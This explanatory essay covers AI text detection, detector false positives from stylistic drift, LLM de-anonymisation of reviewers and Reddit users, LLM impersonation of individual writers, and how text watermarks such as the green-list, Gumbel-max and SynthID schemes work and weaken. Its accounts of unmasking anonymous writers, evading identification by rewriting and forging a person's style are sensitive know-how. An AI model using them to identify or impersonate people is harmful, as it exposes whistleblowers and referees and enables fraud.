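Commercial incentives mostly favour keeping the style. People who want a clear email or a correct explanation have no reason to mind that the prose sounds like a chatbot's, and raters keep rewarding the style. Fiction is different because readers complain of sameness, and a developer could win customers by fixing it. The most irritating habits will probably disappear while others replace them. A developer can tell raters to stop rewarding summaries only after noticing that the model overuses them, and the next round of post-training may amplify some other mild preference.

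### When people start to write like machines

Human writing can also become more like machine prose. People who read chatbots' answers every day may begin to use the same words, even when they write without a chatbot. Geng and Poibeau cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found traces of AI wording in speech as well as in essays and online text. Speech is useful evidence because people rarely repeat a chatbot's output word for word in conversation, though some speakers read from scripts that a model may have written. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap between human and machine prose to keep narrowing as people learn from models' output, but not to close completely.

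If people pick up phrases that are common in machine text, a detector that counts those phrases could wrongly flag many more human essays. Suppose that machine text averages 10 of these phrases per 1,000 words and human text averages 2, with random variation. A detector that flags any 1,000-word essay with at least 7 catches 87% of machine essays and wrongly flags 0.45% of human ones. If people start using 4 per 1,000 words, it wrongly flags 11% of human essays, about 24 times as many, even though machine text still contains the phrases two and a half times as often.

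Raising the threshold to 11 phrases lowers the false positive rate to about 0.3%, but the detector then catches only 42% of machine essays.

Real detectors use many more features and can learn new ones, so the damage should be smaller than in this example. People may also adopt phrases that newer models have already dropped, in which case detectors can stop relying on those phrases. Some writers will instead avoid whatever sounds like a chatbot, perhaps because they fear being accused of using one. Retraining a detector on current human writing would help, but it is harder than it was in 2021 for developers to find recent texts that they can be sure people wrote unaided.

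Published false positive rates often can't show whether the drift has begun, because they come from tests on human texts written before ChatGPT, such as those that Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas used. Drift could be one reason the language models flagged more of the apparently human news articles from November 2026 than of the older texts, but reporters' undisclosed use of AI would have the same effect.

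The drift is also unlikely to be even across writers. If one writer in ten moves from two phrases per 1,000 words to four while everyone else stays the same, the average false positive rate in the example rises only to about 1.5%, but the writers who changed each face an 11% risk of a false positive on every essay. A student who uses a chatbot as a tutor, with the instructor's permission, and then writes every essay without help could easily be one of those writers.

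## Can writing style still show which person wrote a text?

People also have recognisable writing habits, and some can now be identified from a single unsigned page. Identifying a person is harder than telling Claude from Gemini, because there are a few dozen well-known models and billions of people, most of whom have published very little. Scholars were identifying writers by their style long before language models existed, and their best-known success is still a good example of how it works.

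### Counting the word "upon"

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote *The Federalist*, a series of unsigned newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788 that urged the citizens of New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of the 77, but twelve could be by either Hamilton or Madison. Neither man hurried to claim his share, perhaps because both later took political positions that contradicted some of the essays.

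The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the question by counting words. Hamilton and Madison were hard to tell apart because both wrote in the elaborate, oratorical style of the day, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Words tied to an essay's subject didn't help either. In 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, some from outside *The Federalist*, the word "war" was absent from many and appeared more than 14 times per thousand words in a few, because its frequency depends more on the topic than on the writer.

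Mosteller and Wallace therefore wanted words whose frequency hardly changes with the subject. Most of these are function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Madison used "by" at least 11 times per thousand words in 30 of his 50 papers, and Hamilton did so in only 5 of 48. The word that best distinguished the two men was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

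Now take an unsigned essay of 2,000 words. Hamilton would use "upon" six times in it on average, and Madison a third of a time. If each man's uses fall at random through his prose, the probability of finding the word exactly x times, when the average is λ, is given by the Poisson formula:

P(x) = λ^x × e^(−λ) / x!

| Uses of "upon" | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Which way the count points |
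|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 72% | 289 to 1 for Madison |
| 1 | 1.5% | 24% | 16 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.0% | About even |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.4% | 20 to 1 for Hamilton |

To combine several words, Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem, which Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, explains for readers without much mathematics. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if Madison wrote the essay ÷ probability if Hamilton did)

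A reader who thought Hamilton and Madison equally likely, and then found no "upon" in the essay, would put the odds at 289 to 1 for Madison. If the essay's count of "by" were also three times as probable from Madison as from Hamilton, the odds would rise to 867 to 1. With the same evidence, a reader who started at 100 to 1 for Hamilton would end at less than 9 to 1 for Madison.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that words occur independently of one another, but they don't quite. Mosteller and Wallace checked how badly the assumption failed and corrected for it. Nerbonne notes that many later users of the method skipped this step. Mosteller and Wallace also found that words such as "his" cluster more than the Poisson formula predicts, because a writer's rate of using them changes from one piece to the next. A distribution with a thicker tail fitted those words better, and it reduced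 the effect of an unusual count on the odds. In a simpler version of the analysis, they chose and weighted their words on 48 papers of known authorship and then tested them on 48 others, because the words that best separate one set of papers usually separate another set less well.

Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve of the disputed Federalist papers. Time magazine reported that he wrote eleven and that the odds were 80 to 1 that he wrote the twelfth.

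Those odds compare only Madison and Hamilton. If a third person had written an essay, the calculation would still have favoured whichever of the two wrote more like that person. It also cannot detect joint authorship, and some scholars still argue that the two men wrote the disputed essays together. The result is convincing partly because historians had already narrowed the candidates to two.

According to Nerbonne, most later work on authorship kept two of the study's principles, relying on common words and adding up many weak clues. Common words are useful because they appear in every text. Writers also seem to have little conscious control over them, which should make them hard to forge.

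### Checking a single suspect

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes several murder cases in which the killer wrote messages in the victim's name. In one case, Jamie Starbuck sent emails as his dead wife for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

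This is authorship verification, with the woman's own emails as the known writing. If she didn't write the messages, any number of other people might have, so there is no second set of word counts to compare. The linguist therefore has to decide how much resemblance is enough to attribute the messages to her.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, show one way to set that threshold. They took Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people, each of whom had reviewed several kinds of product. A neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise authors converted each review into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measured how differently the reviews were written. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A threshold of about 0.26 best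 separated the two kinds of pair.

Distances between reviews by the same person overlap with distances between reviews by different people, since some people's style changes from one review to the next and some strangers write alike. The AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.96, which means roughly one pair in ten falls on the wrong side of the threshold if the distances in each group follow a bell curve of similar width.

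That may be good enough to justify a closer look at one suspect, but it is no use for searching a large group. Comparing an anonymous review with one review by each of the other 2,143 people would produce more than 200 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but also reject more of the real authors.

Forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, the same quantity that Mosteller and Wallace multiplied. It measures how much more probable the resemblance is if one person wrote all the texts than if two people did. The court can then combine it with other evidence, such as who had the phone.

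Verification is very hard without samples of the suspect's writing, as Garland points out in comparing it with AI detection. Developers of an AI detector can generate as much of a chatbot's prose as they like, but nobody can collect a fair sample of what everyone else might have written.

### Naming a writer with no list of candidates

The strongest language models can now often identify an author without writing samples or a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no candidate list. The models could not simply have remembered any of the 18,677 texts, because some had never been public and the rest had appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Claude Opus 5.5 came out. For a paper, naming any co-author counted as correct, but for Reddit the model had to give the exact username.

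| Texts | Number | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for the ICML 2020 conference | 15,136 | 22.3% | 37.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 9.3% | 40.7% | 41.2% | 56.0% |
| Papers on language processing | 120 | 22.5% | 31.7% | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 22.8% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
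| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 5.2% | 10.0% | 16.8% | 31.1% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 13.0% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 21.4% |

The most striking result comes from reviews by 3,342 anonymous referees for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been a programme chair of the 2020 conference and had ethics approval to study its reviews. He ran this part of the study himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews, and he did not send the reviewers' names to the model providers.

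The conference publishes a list of its reviewers, which someone trying to unmask one would use. On 2,000 of the reviews, Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time without the list and 76% with it. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the best possible score was 84%, and Fable 5.2 identified the writers of about nine in ten of the reviews whose writers were listed. Picking one of the 3,672 names on the list takes about 12 bits of information, compared with 33 to single out one person among everyone alive.

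Identification rates varied widely between people. On Reddit, a few heavy users contributed many of the comments, and Fable 5.2 named only 26% of the 860 users even once. The researchers used only comments of at least 200 words, mostly from forums where people write at length. Someone who posts two lines about football is probably much harder to identify than the 31% figure suggests.

The models were least accurate on published journal reviews, partly because Pangram rated about half of them as AI-generated. The models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Among the rest, Fable 5.2 was right 39% of the time, and 78% of the time on 90 reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

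A model's guess about who wrote a text is of little use unless its stated confidence shows how likely the guess is to be right. The Claude models' confidence is a fairly good guide. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the public texts, and 87% of those guesses were right. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 25% for 72% of the texts, and about 7% of those guesses were right.

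Asking a model the same question again is of limited help because it can repeat a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 judged 1,240 Reddit comments five times each and gave the same answer every time for 404 of them. That answer was right for 310 comments (77%) and wrong for the other 94.

### What gives a writer away

How much a person has written online matters a great deal. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit user's posts and comments in the same forum over a year:

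| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Named by Claude Fable 5.2 | Named by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fiction followed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the writer of all 34 stories by people whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the website Goodreads, but of only 4% of the stories by people with no profile there. The model also named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Developers may include more text from programming forums in training because it helps models write code.

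Nobody outside the AI labs can look up how much of a person's writing a model was trained on, so the researchers gave the model a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. For Opus 5.5, this rating predicted which Reddit accounts the model would identify better than the account's activity did (an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.78). Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, and was right on 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. One model's ratings also predicted another's success, which suggests that the models have learned about the same people.

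Longer reasoning helps a model identify authors who are slightly familiar to it. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Its accuracy on accounts it rated very familiar stayed near 90% at every setting.

Longer texts are easier to attribute, though the evidence is weaker. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. But each group had only about 30 stories, and magazines may give better-known writers more space, which could explain some of the difference.

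Reviewers sometimes cite their own papers, which is an obvious clue to their identity. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews had such a citation, so about three quarters of its correct answers came from reviews without one.

A model could also name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers that Pangram rated as human-written. When the model saw only five keywords and had to name two people who work on the problem, it named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model saw the full text and was asked who wrote it. Knowing the subject therefore accounts for most of its success. The full text added the last 23 points, but it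 contains the authors' favourite references and datasets as well as their prose, so this gain does not measure style alone.

Reviews gave a cleaner result. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. But what a reviewer chooses to criticise also depends on their knowledge and opinions. When Fable 5.2 explained its guesses about ICML reviews, it mentioned technical reasoning or particular earlier work more often if the guess was right, and the general layout of a review more often if it was wrong.

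Mosteller and Wallace excluded words like "war" because they wanted evidence that didn't depend on the subject. A language model also uses the subject, the opinions, the references and the punctuation. Fable 5.2 attributed the story "Lost Child", which appeared in *The New Yorker* in September 2026, to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing its combination of her sentence fragments and her menacing family scenes. Models are therefore very good at suggesting who may have written a text, but their attributions are weaker evidence of authorship, because another writer can choose the same subject much more easily than use "upon" at the same rate.

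### Hiding from identification

The simplest defence is to have a machine rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each writer's style less recognisable without changing the meaning, then had Opus 5.5 and Argon try to name the writer again.

| Texts | Model naming the writer | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 16% |
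| Published reviews | Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting protected the private reviewers best and hardly helped the people who had written papers and stories. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the argument, plot and references, so it helps least when those provide most of the evidence of authorship. Rewriting also protects famous writers less. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 of 34 stories by people it knew very well, and still named 27 or 28 of them after rewriting.

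The figures probably overstate how well rewriting hides an author, because the test did not include Fable 5.2, the best model at identifying authors. The rewriting prompt also told Argon to keep the content. A whistleblower willing to drop identifying details might be harder to identify, though this would weaken the message somewhat. Detectors usually recognise the rewritten text as AI-written, so a referee at a journal that forbids AI-written reviews would reduce the risk of being identified but risk being caught using AI.

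Models seldom refuse to name people when a program queries them directly. Fable 5.2, queried this way, declined or was blocked by the provider on only 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. Through the programming tool Claude Code, it gave no answer on 323 of them, and most of the refusals cited the harm of naming the wrong person. Developers could evidently make refusals more common, but that would not affect anyone running a model with downloadable weights. Those models are still much worse at identifying authors, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named only 5% of the ICML reviewers.

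Deleting old posts does not help against models that have already learned from them, but it might help against future models if nobody has kept a copy.

### Imitating a writer from samples

Verification assumes that hardly anyone else writes like the author. Human forgers have always tried to imitate their target's writing, usually by copying the habits they noticed, as Starbuck did with the semicolon. A language model could in principle also copy habits that nobody notices.

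Zeng and Nini tested this with GPT-4o on emails, text messages and tweets. They gave the model samples of a target author's writing and a text by somebody else, and had it rewrite that text as the target would have. The prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. The six verification methods they ran on the results rejected most of the imitations, and no prompt was consistently better than the others.

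Some methods even rejected the imitations more often than genuine texts by other people. On the emails, the network that Gupta and Ishihara also used had a 69% higher rejection rate for imitations, so it must have rejected fewer than 60% of the emails that other people had really written. The imitations were probably easier to reject because people reuse favourite phrases and constructions, whereas GPT-4o varied its vocabulary more than any of the people it imitated. These methods may have been detecting machine text, although they weren't designed to.

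LambdaG resembles the Federalist study in that it removes topic words and models each writer's grammar from the function words. It did slightly worse on imitations than on other people's texts in all three kinds of writing, which is a reason not to assume that machines can't imitate how a writer uses function words.

Gupta and Ishihara asked six newer models, from late 2025, to write new Amazon reviews in the style of 100 reviewers. They gave each model three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words, and asked it to write about a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the samples was below 0.26. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded, Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time.

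Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, mostly by copying. Its reviews repeated around 700 whole sentences from the samples under each kind of prompt. By comparison, there were 58 such repeats between two sets of each person's own reviews, counted across all 100 people. Gemini also reused sentences with a detail changed, turning "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into the same complaint about "the developers". It copied about as much under a prompt that told the models not to copy. A text search could expose this kind of forgery if the investigator has the copied originals, but not if they have only other samples of the person's writing.

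The test also favored the imitators. Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 people who wrote their reviews most consistently, and found that consistent writers are easier to imitate. Each person's own reviews were only about 0.13 apart, but an imitation could pass at up to twice that distance. A threshold fitted to each writer would have rejected more of the imitations. Writers whose style differed more from everyone else's were not reliably easier or harder to imitate.

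Other studies had mixed results. Gupta and Ishihara report that in a study of ordinary people by Wang and colleagues (2025), four models imitated news articles and emails better than blogs and forum posts. They also report that Alperin and colleagues (2025) attacked verification systems more deliberately with open-source models and got up to 78% of their impersonations accepted. Casual forgery with a chatbot therefore mostly failed against the verification methods of 2025 and 2026, though determined attempts sometimes succeeded. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara tried fine-tuning, which is further training on the target's own writing. Other researchers have found that it works well for imitating a person's style, though it needs more skill and more text.

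Famous writers are a different case because a model may have been trained on their work. Most early research on imitation used novelists, politicians and celebrities for that reason, and in some studies readers failed to notice that a machine had written the text in an individual's style. But readers are easier to fool than verification software, so these results do not show that the software would have failed too.

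### Imitating a writer from memory

Desai and colleagues asked whether a model can imitate ordinary people it encountered in training. They gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that person's style. Then they showed Opus 5.5 each comment and asked who had written it. They counted an account as imitated if the model named it for at least one of the two comments.

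| Did Opus 5.5 rate the account as familiar? | Could it identify the account's real comments? | Accounts | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

The model seems to use the same knowledge to recognise people and to imitate them, since it could imitate the people it could recognise and hardly anyone else. But Opus 5.5 both wrote the imitations and judged them. If it associates a certain user with complaints about compilers, it can write such a complaint and then attribute it to that user, even though a friend of the user, or verification software working from the user's real comments, might reject it. The 45% is therefore evidence that the model has a stable picture of these people, but only weak evidence that it could pass for them.

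That picture could still be useful to a forger. The studies of ordinary writers gave the models a few samples of a stranger's prose, and the Reddit test gave Opus 5.5 none. A forger with both the target's emails and a strong model with knowledge of the target would have more to work with than any of these experiments allowed.

### What a match is worth when someone might have forged it

A likelihood ratio depends on what the alternative is. As an illustration, suppose that a verification test accepts 90% of a person's genuine texts and 10% of texts by strangers, which is roughly how the Amazon reviews came out. Then compare a stranger who is not trying to imitate anyone with two kinds of forger:

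| Who else might have written the text | Chance that the test accepts it | A match favours the claimed author by | A mismatch counts against the claimed author by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger writing naturally | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| A forger who succeeds a third of the time | 33% | 2.7 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| A forger as convincing as the real author | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The middle row is roughly the level Gemini 3 Pro reached at copying style. At that level, a match has lost most of its value as evidence, but a mismatch is still good evidence that somebody else wrote the text. A mismatch was the useful evidence in the Starbuck case. If forgers reach the bottom row, style can no longer verify the author of any text that someone had a reason to forge, even though every test still works on texts that nobody forged.

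Better models therefore make it easier to identify people by their style when they are not disguising it. For example, an ICML referee wrote a review in the ordinary way and nobody had any reason to fake it, so the top row applies. Where there is a motive to forge, better models make style less convincing as evidence, and anyone who wants to disown a genuine message can say that a machine wrote it. How far to believe such a denial depends on facts outside the text, such as whether anybody else stood to gain and how much of the person's writing they could have obtained. Signing a message with a private cryptographic key makes it harder to deny later, and a later forger could not produce the signature.

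People may also use AI to imitate their own style. An instructor who keeps a student's earlier essays can check whether a new one matches them, but the student can give the same essays to a chatbot as samples. On the evidence so far, most models would not reproduce the student's style closely enough to pass this check, and if a model copied whole sentences, the instructor could find them in the earlier essays.

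Running an AI detector on the same essay would catch many of the forgeries that pass the style check. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed about one in ten imitations of well-known writers. If a third of forged essays passed the style check and a tenth of those passed the detector, about 3% would get through both. The true share is probably higher, because the two checks are unlikely to fail independently. A forgery built from the student's own sentences looks both more like the student's writing and more like human writing.

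## How can a watermark mark text that reads like any other?

Style becomes weaker evidence of authorship as models learn to write like people in general, or like one person. A watermark should still work then, but there seems to be nowhere to put one. If machine text matched human text exactly, no detector that judges from the text alone could do better than guessing.

The watermark is a match between the text's words and a secret list. Suppose people finish "The harvest failed because of the" with "drought" half the time and "rain" half the time, and a model does the same. For each such choice, the model's operator tosses a coin, adds the result to the list, and has the model use "drought" for heads and "rain" for tails. Readers still see each word half the time, but the model's words always agree with the list. A person's words agree with it only half the time, so a person has about a one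 in a million chance of matching all the tosses over 20 choices.

The total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine texts in this example is 0, so the limit on detectors still applies to anyone who has only the text. The operator also has the tosses and can compare pairs of one word and one toss. The TV between human and machine is 0.5 for one pair and almost 1 for 20 pairs.

In real watermarks, the program calculates each toss from a secret key and the last few words of the text, so it doesn't need a list of tosses. The calculation, a pseudorandom function, always gives the same result for the same key and words, but the results look random to anyone without the key. Anyone with the key can recalculate the tosses from the text, without the prompt or the model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead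 of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew the digits and saw all the moves could work out that the moves came from pi.

### A secret list of favoured words

The easiest scheme to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. The program does three things before it draws each token:

1. It feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks unrelated to it.
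2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary, and puts a fixed share of the tokens, say half, on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. It makes the green tokens more likely.

In a strict version, the program never picks a red token. The watermark is then easy to detect, because an unmarked text would have 16 green tokens in a row only about once in 65,000 times. But it damages the writing, since the program can't write "Barack Obama" if "Obama" is red after "Barack".

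The softer version mostly affects choices where several words would fit. It multiplies the weight of every green token by a constant, about 7.4 in one of the main tests. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the program picks the green one 88% of the time. If "Obama" is red but the model gives it a probability of 99.9%, the program still writes it 99.3% of the time.

A checker rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote without knowing the lists should have hit them at the rate of chance. The checker measures the surplus with a z-score:

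z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is how much the count typically varies by luck. Here are two texts that are both 65% green, with half the vocabulary on the green list:

| Green tokens | Expected by luck | Typical variation | z | Chance of so many in an unmarked text |
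|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of 200 | 100 | 7.07 | 4.24 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 26 of 40 | 20 | 3.16 | 1.90 | About 1 in 35 |

The first result is strong evidence of a watermark. The second is weak, since a teacher who checked 35 human-written paragraphs of that length should expect one to score this high. These chances come from a bell curve, which fits short texts only roughly. Exact counting gives about 1 in 75,000 for the first result and 1 in 25 for the second. A text that is 65% green needs 178 tokens to reach a threshold of z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would pass.

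Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on 200-token continuations of news-like web pages by a small model, OPT-1.3B. The continuations had 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% passed the threshold. All the misses were among the quarter of the texts where the model had the least freedom of choice. In typical misses, the model was reproducing memorised text.

Repetition can cause the checker to flag human writing as watermarked. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article about Barack Obama gains a green token every time it gives his full name. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

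Unlike a style detector's false positive rate, a watermark's doesn't depend on who is writing or how. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), defines the rate for any fixed text, with the chance coming from the random choice of key. The non-native speakers whom style detectors flagged in 2023 wrote predictable prose, which is no more likely to be green than any other prose. This guarantee is limited because an operator keeps the same key for a while, so a writer whose favourite phrases happen to be green under that key would score slightly high on every essay. Counting repeated phrases only once removes most of this effect within a single text.

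The green list's main weakness is that it changes what the model writes. After "the", the watermark boosts the same half of the vocabulary in every conversation. Someone who collected enough output could notice that certain words follow "the" too often, and the boost might make answers worse on some tasks.

### Randomness that comes from a key

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave to work at OpenAI, worked out a scheme in autumn 2022 that favours no word on average. He described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. If several tokens are equally likely, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each a random-looking number, then picks the one with the highest number.

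Usually the tokens are not equally likely, so the program has to take their probabilities into account. The standard method, which *Watermarking Notes*, a set of lecture notes, calls the Gumbel-max trick, gives every token a number U between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the highest score, where

score = U^(1/p)

and p is the token's probability. Here is one draw, with invented figures:

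| Token | Probability p | Number U from the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| drought | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| rain | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| war | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

The program writes "rain". With other preceding words, the numbers would be different and "drought" might win.

Over many draws, "drought" wins exactly half the time and "rain" 30% of the time, as they would without a watermark. To see why, take a token with probability p. Its score is below any level x with probability x^p. All the other tokens together have probability 1 − p, so all of their scores are below x with probability x^(1−p). Combining the two and adding up over every possible level gives

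∫ p·x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = ∫ p dx = p

with x running from 0 to 1.

A checker with the key sees only that the word is "rain" and that the number for "rain" at that point was 0.90. If a person chose the words, the numbers average 0.5, because the person didn't know the key. If the program chose them, the average for a word with probability p is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a word with probability 0.5 and 0.91 for one with probability 0.1. The checker doesn't need the probabilities, which depend on a prompt that nobody outside the conversation has. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

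In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (August 2026), Aaronson argues that this kind of watermark has no original text to spoil. Before the draw there are many possible answers, most of them about equally good, and the key determines which one comes out. He was replying to writers who objected, when Anthropic announced that Claude would carry such a watermark, that a program can't hide a signal in its choice of words without making some of the words worse. If the objection applies to any watermark, it applies to the green list, which does shift the probabilities.

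Aaronson's scheme has a different flaw: the same preceding words always produce the same numbers. If a user asks the model a hundred times to repeat "The harvest failed because of the" and finish the sentence, an unmarked model will give several different endings, while the marked one may give "rain" every time. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) write that the scheme's guarantee holds only if no two texts share a run of words beyond a certain length.

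### A tournament between words

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the first text watermark in wide use, picks each token by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain it with a small version that has eight competitors and three rounds:

1. The program draws eight tokens from the model's probabilities. Likely tokens may turn up several times.
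2. The key and the last four tokens of the text give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. The program pairs the eight at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The four winners play again with the second round's values, and then the last two with the third's. The program writes the winner.

Two different tokens in a match are equally likely to win, because neither is more likely to have the higher value. Averaged over keys, the winner is therefore a random draw from the model. This works only when each match has two competitors. Suppose three tokens meet, two of them "drought" and one "rain". The two copies of "drought" always have the same value, so "rain" wins five times in twelve instead of one time in three, and rare words become too common. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches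 as an option for operators who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality.

The checker averages the values of the tokens in the text over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. When two different tokens meet in a match, the winner has a 1 three quarters of the time, because it has a 0 only if both tokens do. When two copies of the same token meet, the winner is no more likely than usual to have a 1. Each round leaves less variety among the competitors, so later rounds add less evidence. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would start with over a billion tokens, so a program has to calculate the outcome from the probabilities instead.

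To avoid repeated endings, SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the four-token sequence before it has already appeared in the response. This protects each individual answer, but different answers to the same prompt still become somewhat more alike.

DeepMind tested the watermark by sending a random share of users' queries to a watermarked version of its chatbot Gemini and an equal number to the ordinary version. Over about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked version but were well within what chance would produce. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking also increased a small model's time per token by less than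 1%.

That is about as good as evidence from users gets, but it is an average over what people happened to ask, and few people rate an answer lower for being too similar to the one they got yesterday. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that a test can miss some class of prompts on which a watermark does harm.

### No choice, no mark

All three schemes can mark text only where the model could have written something else. The entropy of the model's output measures this freedom, so it limits the mark. If a token has probability 1, its average number in Aaronson's scheme is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as in human text. In the tournament, all eight candidates are that token, so it always wins.

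Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Newton's most famous work and has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so that word can't carry any evidence of who wrote it. Text has only its words, with nothing like the spare pixel values that can hold a mark in an image, so its small set of symbols is a problem here too, even for someone with the key.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the room runs out. Suppose that a green-list program gets a green token 80% of the time where it has a real choice, and 50% of the time, by luck, where it has none:

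| Tokens with a real choice | Share of all tokens that are green | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 45 |
| Half | 65% | 178 |
| One in five | 56% | About 1,100 |
| One in twenty | 51.5% | About 17,800 |

The length in the last row is about that of a novella. Most of it is needed only because the fixed tokens add noise to the count and no signal. A checker who knew which tokens had been free could ignore the rest and would need only about 900 tokens in all. Without the prompt, nobody can be certain which tokens were free, though another language model could make a decent guess.

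People disagree about how much room computer code leaves for a watermark. Anthropic expects code to carry less of the mark than most prose, because changing one symbol often breaks a program. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether code had enough entropy, and Aaronson answered that most of it has plenty, since a programmer can choose names and spacing, and can write a+b or b+a. The reader replied that many projects run formatting tools that fix the spacing, and that models copy the naming habits of the code they are working on. Both could be right about different projects, since a new script with long comments probably has room for a mark and a three-line fix in an old codebase probably doesn't.

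Proofreading leaves even less of the mark. The chatbot generates every token of the corrected essay, but for nearly all of them the only reasonable choice is the writer's own word. Suppose it freely chooses 20 tokens out of 1,300, and all 20 are green. Ten of them would have been green by chance, so the surplus is 10 tokens against a typical variation of 18, and z is about 0.55, too low for a checker to detect. Like the style detectors' misses on polished text, this matters only where a rule bans all AI help. A translation does carry the mark, even if a person wrote the original, because the chatbot chooses every word.

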